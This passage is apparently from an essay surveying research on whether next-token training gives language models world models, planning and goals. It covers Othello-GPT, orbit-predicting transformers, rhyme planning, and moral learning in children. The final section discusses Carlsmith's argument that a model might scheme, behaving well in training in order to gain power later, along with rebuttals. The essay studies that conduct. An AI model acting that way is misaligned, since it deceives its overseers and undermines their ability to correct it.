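The best-known early evidence for world models came from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, later nicknamed Othello-GPT, on transcripts that listed only the squares where the players had placed pieces. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. Li and colleagues could still read the contents of the board from the network's activations, and when they altered the representation of a square, the predicted moves changed accordingly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear readout was enough to recover the board if it labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

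This is what the principle predicts, since the board determines which moves are legal for the rest of the game. Networks can learn even squares that don't affect the next move, because training also strengthens computations that help predict later moves. But a readout shows only that the information is present. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and a readout can't show which one the network uses.

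In an earlier study, from 2024, Vafa and other colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Teoh and colleagues recount that the models were nearly perfect at choosing a legal next turn, but the street map implied by their routes had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist.

Teoh and colleagues repeated the experiment with longer training, and the transformer's preferred turn was now legal every time in ordinary tests. They also gave it pairs of routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Such routes belong to the same predictive state, but the model continued them identically only 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced most of its choices with random legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 97 to 85 per cent. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal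 state, identical continuations rose to 71 per cent and valid routes with detours to 95 per cent. This extra objective biases the network towards compact summaries of the past, so the faulty map was due partly to the network's learning biases.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues introduced a test for which state a network generalises by, which they call an inductive bias probe. For Othello it works like this:

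1. The researchers choose a candidate for the state, here the position on the board.
2. They give each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that move sequences leading to the same board always share a label.
3. They train a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, and repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.
4. Each copy predicts labels for sequences it has not trained on.
5. The researchers compare these predictions across pairs of sequences. If the network generalises by board, sequences with the same board should get the same label, and sequences with different boards should often get different ones.

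No single set of predictions is correct, because the labels are random. The test measures which sequences the network treats as alike. Vafa and colleagues also applied it to a simpler world in which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line with five positions. The table gives scores for transformers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

| | Same state, same label | Different states, different labels |
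|---|---|---|
| Line, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, no pretraining | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, pretrained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The pretrained transformer always chose a legal move on the line and nearly always did in Othello. But pretraining on Othello made it no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. Four other kinds of network got better at treating identical boards alike, but they also got worse at telling different ones apart.

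Vafa and colleagues found that the networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards allowed the same legal moves. When they trained a network to draw the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

An ideal predictor would not confuse such boards, because they can lead to different legal moves later, even though the difference doesn't affect the next prediction. Shai and colleagues' second experiment suggests a possible reason for the confusion. If a network no longer represents such distinctions in its final layer, further training that builds mainly on that layer will miss them. That would reconcile the result with Othello-GPT, whose board can be read from its internal layers. The Othello scores also cover only a small part of the game, since all 210 test openings rearrange the same ten moves.

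In the other main test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

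The result shows that no single simple law describes the network's answers. The network probably didn't learn the strange formulas as laws, because a program that has to fit a formula to poor predictions will return something odd whatever caused the errors.

A fairer objection is that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network can predict orbits without representing it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the further training, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses. The network still did not recover Newton's law.

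### Ellipses or forces

Vafa and colleagues compare their network to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who could predict orbits from their geometry before Isaac Newton explained them by forces. The principle about predictive states does not determine which of these approaches a network will learn. If the mass of the sun is known, four numbers determine where a planet will go: two for its position and two for its velocity. Four numbers also describe the size, elongation and orientation of its ellipse and its place on the ellipse, and each set can be calculated from the other. A network that uses ellipses therefore distinguishes exactly the same histories as one that uses forces. The two would make different predictions only in situations outside the data, for example if a passing star disturbed the planet.

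In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why Vafa and colleagues' transformer had not learned the forces, and changed three things about the training.

Liu and colleagues began with how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At first, the network treats neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, so it has to learn from the data which are close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of the true coordinate from the token representations had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map can hardly calculate distances, let alone forces. In a simpler experiment with waves, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Liu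 and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

With continuous coordinates, small errors grew when the network predicted an orbit step by step, using each prediction as input for the next, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every data set size they tried.

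The network could now predict orbits well from a clean map of space, but it still represented ellipses. The last change was to limit how far back it could look. Newton's law needs only two positions to predict the next one. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\, \frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and $GM$ sets the strength of the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Fitting an ellipse is easier with many positions. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different limits and measured how well a linear readout could recover each kind of quantity:

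| Positions the network can see | Forces ($R^2$) | Shape and orientation of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

This is the clearest modern example of the problem raised by the English yes/no question. The orbits are the same in both rows and fit both accounts, and the network's design determines which account it represents. In one respect, this is a better test case than grammar, because the researchers chose the bias and could vary it while keeping everything else fixed.

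The networks given more positions also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A developer choosing between the networks by their loss would therefore have picked the one that represents ellipses. This result challenges the hope that better prediction will lead a model to the underlying mechanism, since the network that represented the mechanism most clearly was the worse predictor.

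The experiment was simpler than the one it was meant to explain, because every sun had the same mass, whereas the mass varied in Vafa and colleagues' data. When the mass is unknown, two positions are not enough to predict a third, so limiting the network to two positions would not have worked there. The evidence for forces also comes from readouts, which show that a quantity is present in the network but not that the network would use it on a new task. Liu and colleagues expect a network that represents forces to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation.

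### From small worlds to varied text

The model's design made a similar difference in planning puzzles. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers on sequences of actions, such as picking up and stacking blocks, to predict which actions were possible at each point. In the blocks puzzle, a standard transformer got every action right in 99 per cent of its training sequences but in only 24 per cent of sequences up to four times as long. A version whose attention favours the most recent relevant action scored nearly 100 per cent on both. That bias suits the task because whether a block is free depends on the last action that affected it.

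Even the standard transformer had learned more than its failures suggest. Núñez-Molina and colleagues used its answers on short sequences to work out what each action requires and changes. An ordinary planning program then used these rules to solve every test problem in the blocks puzzle. So a network can contain the information needed for a correct world model and still fail to apply it. But this transformer had unusually good evidence, since its training data labeled impossible actions and included extra steps that revealed the state at the start and end of each sequence.

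Large language models train on more varied data than any of these networks. The orbit models trained only on coordinates. Ordinary text includes physics textbooks, worked examples and arguments about gravity, so a language model has direct evidence for Newton's law and doesn't have to discover it. But it may still not use the law to continue a column of coordinates, so tests of whether a model has learned mechanics should check its explanations and its numerical predictions separately.

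Varied text should also make more distinctions useful for prediction. The board affects bare Othello transcripts only through the moves, but when people write about games, it also affects their comments about who is winning and which corner is in danger. Representing the whole board should therefore help more in predicting such text. If so, models trained on varied text should confuse fewer states than Vafa and colleagues' networks did. This is an inference from the principle, and none of these experiments tested it.

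Variety in the text doesn't help a model choose between two explanations that make the same predictions about all of it. Which one the model learns then depends on things like tokens, attention and context length, as it did with the orbits. Language models usually read numbers as tokens and can look back over very long contexts, which are two of the conditions under which models failed to learn forces. When a model trains on long records of measurements that nobody has explained in words, a forecaster should therefore expect it to find accurate predictive patterns before it finds the mechanism.

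The inductive bias probe may be the most useful of these tests for language models, because developers rely on a model to extend its post-training examples sensibly to new cases. How it extends them depends on which situations it already treats as alike. In Vafa and colleagues' experiments, networks that did better on the probe also learned new tasks about the Othello board better.

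## Does training on the next token produce planning?

To lead up to a rhyme, a model has to represent a word that is still several tokens away. Next-token training doesn't seem to reward this, because the loss at each position scores only the next token.

Next-token training could produce planning partly because errors on later tokens also change how the model processes earlier ones during training. This also helps explain why a model trained on Othello moves represents squares that don't affect the next move.

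### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for why a model's activations contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help later. For example, representing that a text is about cooking helps predict both the next word and the tenth word after it, so the model doesn't have to prepare separately for the later word.

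Wu and colleagues used myopic training to separate the two. In ordinary training, the loss at one position also adjusts what the model computes at earlier positions. Myopic training blocks that adjustment, so the model can still use its earlier activations, but training doesn't shape them for that purpose. If a myopic model predicts worse than an ordinary one, the difference measures how much pre-caching contributes.

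The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. At each position the network received a random number $x$. Usually it only had to repeat that number, but with probability $p$ it had to add up $\sin(10x)$ for the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine as its number arrives doesn't help at that position, but it avoids computing ten at once later. Ordinary networks had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, while myopic ones had losses between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary networks prepared the sines even when $p$ was 0.01, where a given sine has a $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent, chance of never being needed.

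Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2 from scratch:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Myopic training, which keeps a model from preparing for later tokens, raised loss by 0.12, while removing all access to earlier tokens raised it by 2.05. Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the information small language models carry about later tokens comes from breadcrumbs, features computed for the current token that also help predict later ones. In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the increase in loss from myopic training grew with model size. But they started those larger models from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training, so part of the growth could reflect how much a larger model had to unlearn.

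### Three routes for the training signal

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a third explanation and a way to trace where a single feature comes from. They start from the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter and determines how training adjusts them. Take the network's activation at one layer and one position $i$. Let $L_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be its gradient when no training signal may pass through the chosen activation ("sg" stands for "stop gradient"). The full gradient then splits into three parts:

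$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\left(\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}\right)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from using this activation to predict the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from later positions that use it. The shared part doesn't pass through the activation, but it matters because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. If training builds a circuit because it helps at position 40, that circuit also runs at position 10, where it may be useless. The split is exact because the third part adds back the terms subtracted in the first two, and positions before $i$ can't use the activation.

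Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on sequences of ten random tokens followed by ten tokens chosen from the most common so far. During the first ten, knowing which token is most common doesn't help predict the next one. They blocked pre-caching with myopic training and sharing by using separate parameters for the two halves. Networks with both routes blocked represented the most common token worst during the first half, and restoring either route improved that representation.

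In a second task, the later tokens were those that had most often followed the token "A", so the network had to mark every token that came right after an "A". Myopic networks couldn't learn this task at all. The mark helps prediction only when a later calculation uses it, so without pre-caching, nothing in training favored creating it. Pre-caching lets a network learn computations with several steps, while sharing can only spread a feature that is already useful somewhere.

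To study a network trained in the ordinary way, Rofin and colleagues located a feature in the finished network, then repeated the training run with the same seed and data. At each step, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final form. They applied this method to Othello, counting a square as useful if flipping its piece would change the legal next moves. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for each route's contribution. An interval entirely above zero means that the route helped to build the representation.

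| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct route did not clearly support the useless squares, but the other two routes did. The shared route contributed most, presumably because a square that is irrelevant at one point in a game matters at many others. This explains why researchers can recover the whole board from such networks, and why Vafa and colleagues found that the networks confuse boards with the same legal moves. The useless squares were harder to read out than the useful ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The analysis covers one network and 16 central squares.

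Rofin and colleagues then trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. Myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and ordinary ones 2.53 (perplexities of about 27 and 13). Yet linear readouts recovered each word's part of speech and grammatical role about equally well from both. How far into the story an excerpt came from was the feature that did depend on pre-caching. Simple syntax therefore doesn't seem to need pre-caching, though these labels are much easier than the hierarchical rule for questions.

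The gap of 0.76 is six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, although GPT-2 is much larger. So the importance of pre-caching doesn't simply increase with size. The stories, the four-layer network and the short training could all have contributed to the difference.

Finally, Rofin and colleagues studied Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They switched off about 14,500 features one at a time and compared each one's effect on the next token with its effect on later tokens. Features with mostly delayed effects often concerned computer code or the formal structure of a text. The researchers also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the model's activations. If pre-caching caused this look-ahead, the map should have relied on features with delayed effects, but it relied on them less than on other features. This is only a correlation in a finished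 model, but it supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis and means successfully reading out a future word is weak evidence of planning.

### When the correct prefix gives the answer away

One common argument is that next-token prediction must be able to produce planning because the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities, and a perfect predictor of a planner's text would therefore write as if it planned. A common reply is that small errors accumulate. With a 1 per cent chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out that both sides assume training finds a good next-token predictor, and devise a simple task in which it doesn't.

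The network receives a list of arrows between numbered nodes, a start and a goal, and has to write out the path. Several paths leave the start and only one reaches the goal. Here is a small example with start 7 and goal 4, with the arrows in random order:

1→8, 7→2, 9→4, 5→1, 2→9, 7→5

The correct answer is 7, 2, 9, 4. During training, the network predicts each node after seeing the correct nodes before it, a procedure known as teacher forcing:

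| Correct path so far | Next node | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | Work out which path ends at 4 |
| 7, 2 | 9 | Find the arrow that leaves 2 |
| 7, 2, 9 | 4 | Find the arrow that leaves 9 |

Only the first prediction requires looking ahead. For the others, the network can copy the node at the end of the correct arrow and ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. A network that uses this cheat and assigns 2 and 5 equal probability has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, on the first node and zero on the other two.

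The remaining loss ought to push the network towards the real solution, which is to work backwards from 4 to 9 to 2, but the first prediction doesn't improve until every step is right. If a network could try ten possible operations at each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would do better than chance, and getting four steps right would not improve the prediction at all. Training on the later nodes could have rewarded partial solutions, since finding that 9 comes before 4 is the first step backwards. But once the network has learned the shortcut, the loss on those nodes is already close to zero, so partial solutions would barely reduce it.

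Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a different kind of network. The networks learned the answers for 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right path no more often than chance, which is half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, even when it was the wrong one.

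Two changes helped. Writing the path backwards from the goal made every step easy, and even networks without pretraining learned the task. The other change replaced the correct nodes in the input with blanks, so the networks could not use them as a shortcut. This often made the task too hard to learn, but on some easier graphs the networks succeeded. On those graphs they learned the later nodes first, as one would expect if they were working backwards.

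This failure is different from the ones nativists describe. The training data rule out the cheat, because a network that uses it gets the first node wrong half the time. The networks could represent the right solution, but training didn't find it. Pre-caching couldn't help, because training on later tokens rewards early preparation only if there is no easier way to predict them.

It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels might learn to write plausible resolutions from the preceding pages without learning how novelists set them up, but they didn't test this. Next-token training also doesn't fail on all path-finding tasks. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained on path-finding computed information about many upcoming tokens before writing the first, even when trained only on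 the next token. Models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar mostly had information about the next few tokens. A model that can write out its reasoning can also avoid the problem by writing the path backward before it answers.

### From "rabbit" to "an accountant"

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported planning in the company's assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" in the model's activations at the end of the first line, before the reply began. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the middle of the line as well as the rhyme. When they inserted a feature for "green", the line could end in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Maar, Paperno and colleagues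 point out in *What's the Plan?* (2026) that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't examine.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the finding into a definition with two conditions. A model engages in latent planning if it has a representation of a later word or concept that

- causes the model to produce that word (forward planning), and
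- causes it to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is Austin". That isn't latent planning, because the model would write "is" whether or not it had already represented "Austin".

A simple test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right only if the next word is something like "accountant". Of the 458 sentences tried on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, 105 needed "an". Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Performance rose smoothly with size, and the model with 14 billion parameters got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. The smaller models could often supply the right noun once they were given the correct article. In a similar test about animals that leave a group, small models wrote "there are 1 dog". They could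 calculate the number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that represented the upcoming noun. Switching these features off made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right. Boosting them fivefold made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models favoured by default. The same mechanism appeared in sentences about numbers of animals, where it is less plausible that the model stores the words as a single phrase, as it might with "an accountant". The results did not extend to Spanish articles, where the choice of "el" or "la" depends on the noun. No model got more than 60 per cent of the "la" cases right, and changing the features had little effect.

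The puzzle about the loss doesn't arise for "an accountant", because the writer of the training text chose "an" to fit "accountant", so a model that represents "accountant" early will predict the next token better. In Rofin and colleagues' terms, the direct route is enough. Next-token prediction therefore rewards planning wherever writers' earlier words depend on later ones. An article depends completely on its noun, but a line that ends in "rabbit" could begin in many ways, so knowing the rhyme helps only a little in predicting its early words.

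### Which models plan a rhyme?

That would explain why Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. The largest model they analysed rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which satisfies the first condition. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did. In most couplets the model seemed to begin the second line without a plan and retrieve the rhyme near the end. In a few it prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

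Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion using a simpler method on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 would normally write "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

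To test for backward planning, researchers removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model filled in the intended rhyme more often than chance. When the model had been steered towards a new rhyme, the filled-in words favoured that rhyme at similar rates. The researchers also steered answers to questions towards a different noun, such as "heart" instead of "eye". In all 23 models, the article before the noun shifted towards the one that fits the new noun, such as "a" instead of "an".

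The two studies reach different conclusions about couplets partly because they used different tests. Removing the first line, as Maar and colleagues did, shows more clearly which ending the second line makes likely by itself. But it doesn't rule out an effect of topic. Lines that end in "rain" or "pain" share subjects as well as sounds, so steering towards them could make the model write about weather, after which "rain" is a natural ending without any plan. The article test is less open to this objection. The studies also used different standards. Hanna and Ameisen looked for models that reliably chose the right word, while Maar and colleagues accepted a shift in frequency.

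In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where a model stores the upcoming rhyme. A model could prepare the rhyme before starting the second line, in which case the line break would be a natural place to store it, or it could look back at the last word of the first line whenever it needs a rhyme. In the largest model of each of three families, Ma and Rui could read the upcoming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the words that followed. In ordinary text, attempts to read a word eight tokens ahead from the activations did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

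They then replaced some of the model's activations, as it wrote, with activations from a line that ended differently. For example, they gave the model a line ending in "fright" but inserted activations from the same line with "fear" as its last word. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the inserted ending.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
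| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen-3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

In the ten other models Ma and Rui tested, replacing the line break worked at most 7 per cent of the time. Of the models they tested, only the largest Gemma 3 model used the rhyme information stored at the line break. They found five attention heads that copy this information from the last word to the line break about halfway through the network. Maar and colleagues had found a similar effect in this model, and also in a Gemma 2 model that Ma and Rui didn't test.

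The high figures for the last word are not evidence of planning, because a model that uses the rhyme only at the end of the second line would also switch from "night" to "appear" if someone changed "fright" to "fear". Even the result for the line break shows only that the model carries a rhyme sound forward, not that it has chosen a word or is preparing for one.

### Prediction alone or post-training?

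Most of these models had more than next-token training:

| Study | Models | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Yes, with base versions in one comparison |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | 12 with, 11 without |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Not stated |

The best evidence about prediction alone comes from the 11 base models (models that have had only pretraining) in Maar and colleagues' study. Steering towards a different noun changed the article in all of them, and the base version of the largest Gemma 3 model also responded to steering at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen found that base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better than the post-trained versions at choosing "an", though worse at choosing "is" for a single animal. They compared only these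 base models' outputs, not their internal features. Next-token training on ordinary text therefore seems to be enough for a model to plan a noun and choose "a" or "an" to fit it, and probably to carry a rhyme forward.

Nobody has yet proved that next-token training alone produces the kind of planning Lindsey and colleagues described, in which a model chooses a particular word and builds most of a line around it. Their example comes from a post-trained model, as do the weaker results for couplets in Qwen-3. The evidence that planning increases with model size comes from models much smaller than the best ones of late 2026, so we can infer little from it about how far ahead the best models plan.

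Post-training may add to planning. Instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) scored higher than base models on most of Maar and colleagues' measures. But they also rhymed better, and all the rhyming measures rose together, so the higher scores could reflect more practice with such requests. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers, could make a real difference. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is given the correct "an" and continues from there. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own "a", and a poor early choice can lower the reward for the whole answer.

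## Does training on text give a model goals?

A model that prepares for a rhyme is aiming at something, but only within a line of verse. People who worry about AI systems usually use "goal" more broadly, to mean a preference about outcomes that would guide a system's behaviour in many different situations. Text contains a lot of evidence about such goals because the people who wrote it had them. But those people wanted very different things, so learning to predict what they wrote doesn't necessarily give a model goals of its own.

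Before anyone asked this about language models, philosophers had asked whether children could learn right and wrong from what they see and hear.

### The poverty of the moral stimulus

By about age three, children distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most say that children may eat dessert before dinner if their family has no rule against it, but that hurting people is wrong even if their parents have no rule against it. The philosopher Susan Dwyer argued in 1999 that explicit teaching could not explain such abilities unless someone showed how children extract moral rules from "the barrage of parental imperatives and evaluations". Mixing Memory's *Poverty of Stimulus in Ethics* (2004), a critical blog post, quotes the passage.

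In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) asked 125 adults which actions were permissible in a range of scenarios. The adults largely agreed in their judgements but gave widely different reasons and could not state the principles that seemed to guide them. Mikhail and his colleagues inferred that nobody teaches these principles explicitly and proposed that they develop from an inborn faculty. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail later traced many such judgements to a prohibition on intentional battery and to the principle of double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect where it would forbid the same harm as a means.

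Something that isn't explicitly taught need not be inborn, because children can also learn by observation. Mixing Memory points out that children learn most things this way, and that Dwyer offered no systematic study of what they hear. For example, adults may well sound different when they scold a child for hitting than for eating dessert early. The moral argument therefore lacked the same kind of evidence as the linguistic one did before anyone had counted how often children hear the relevant questions.

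Shaun Nichols and other empiricists replied with a theory of how children could learn the rules. Many moral rules forbid doing something but not letting it happen. Most people think they must keep their own promises, but not that they must stop strangers from breaking theirs. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues explain this by the size principle in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*. If every rebuke a child hears is about something a person did, each one makes the narrower rule, which forbids only doing it, more likely. May (2023) notes in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* that recorded conversations suggest adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do.

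However, adults in experiments draw the narrow conclusion after a single example. Even if half of all violations of the broader rule were cases of letting something happen, one example would only double the odds of the narrow rule, so adults must already expect rules to be about actions. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, argue that people learn this expectation too, because most of the rules they meet are about actions. They found that the preference for narrow rules shifts with the rules people have learned, which counts against a fixed inborn constraint but not against an inborn starting point that experience can change.

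Nativists object that the theory assumes concepts such as agent, intention and cause, as well as the list of candidate rules. Perfors and colleagues' model of grammar learning had the same limitation. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, Mikhail adds that what children learn is far richer than "share your toys" and resembles a legal code, with theories of crime, contract and agency. May also doubts that narrow rules are enough, since people often wrong each other by failing to do something, such as when they don't pay a debt or answer an email. So Nichols and his colleagues have shown that people could learn some of the disputed distinctions from ordinary evidence, but not that they could learn all of them this way.

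May suggests that AI could test the theory, because a system that failed to learn moral rules under a child's conditions would be evidence against it. Large language models don't learn under those conditions. Their training text includes ethics textbooks, advice columns and court judgments, so they have plenty of direct evidence about what people consider wrong.

The harder question is what such models do with their knowledge of moral rules. People normally follow the rules of grammar they have learned, but they can know a moral rule and break it. To write a convincing blackmailer, a novelist has to understand why blackmail is wrong. A model needs the same understanding to predict both the blackmailer's lines and the victim's, and nothing in that task favours either character's aims.

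### Models of many agents

In 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous essay *Simulators* used this idea to propose that a pretrained model contains models of many agents and has no goals of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the idea for AI assistants. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, or characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

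They illustrate the first stage with a story that a pretrained model continued. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model wrote that David gave her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model had to represent what both characters wanted, but it would make no sense to ask which of them the model itself supported.

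The view also predicts that if developers train a model to respond to a prompt in a certain way, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would respond that way. In the strictest form of the view, this change again follows Bayes' rule, with characters in place of rules of grammar. The model's bias is how plausible each character was for the Assistant before this training, which depends largely on pretraining. Marks and colleagues think the strict form goes too far, because post-trained models have some internal features that their pretrained versions lack. But the view still explains why training on a few examples of a behaviour could change much more than that behaviour.

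### How many goals fit?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more worrying argument about which goals a model might acquire. He considers a very capable model that developers have trained on long and varied tasks, and that knows it is in training. Such a model might scheme, meaning that it behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to scheme, since behaving badly would risk having that goal trained away. Goals that would make it behave well for other reasons have to be much more specific. Carlsmith concludes that if many more of the goals that fit good behaviour would lead to scheming, and we don't know which goals training favours, we should take the possibility of a schemer seriously. He admits that the argument isn't rigorous.

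Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that counting possibilities provides no evidence. By the same reasoning, neural networks should overfit, doing well on their training examples and badly on new ones. Far more functions fit the training data but give nonsense elsewhere than fit the data and generalise, yet trained networks usually generalise. Belrose and Pope also questioned whether a network contains goals as distinct, countable objects.

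Carlsmith answered that the fact that networks don't overfit is no reason to ignore the number of scheming goals, unless someone can say which property training favours and show that schemers lack it. In his analogy, Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a reasonable guess. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but that tells us little about what he likes to eat.

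All the goals in the count fit the training behaviour, so the data don't separate them. The odds of a schemer are then

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{other})} = \frac{N_S}{N_O} \times \frac{\bar w_S}{\bar w_O}$$

where $N_S$ and $N_O$ are the numbers of scheming and other goals that fit, and $\bar w_S$ and $\bar w_O$ are the average weights that the training process gives to a goal of each kind. The counting argument is about the first ratio and treats the second as unknown. In Bob's city, equal weights give a 91 per cent chance of a Chinese restaurant. If Bob finds each Mexican restaurant 100 times as attractive as any other, there is a 91 per cent chance that he chose a Mexican one. The count alone can't tell us which of these answers is nearer the truth, and goals are even harder to count than restaurants. "Make paperclips" is one goal, or many if we list every colour of paperclip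 separately.

Counting the rules that fit the training data is not enough to predict which one a network will learn. In their experiments on English questions, McCoy and colleagues trained different networks on the same sentences. The tree-structured network learned the hierarchical rule, while the LSTMs learned the linear one. A prediction based only on the number of rules that fit those sentences would have been the same for both.

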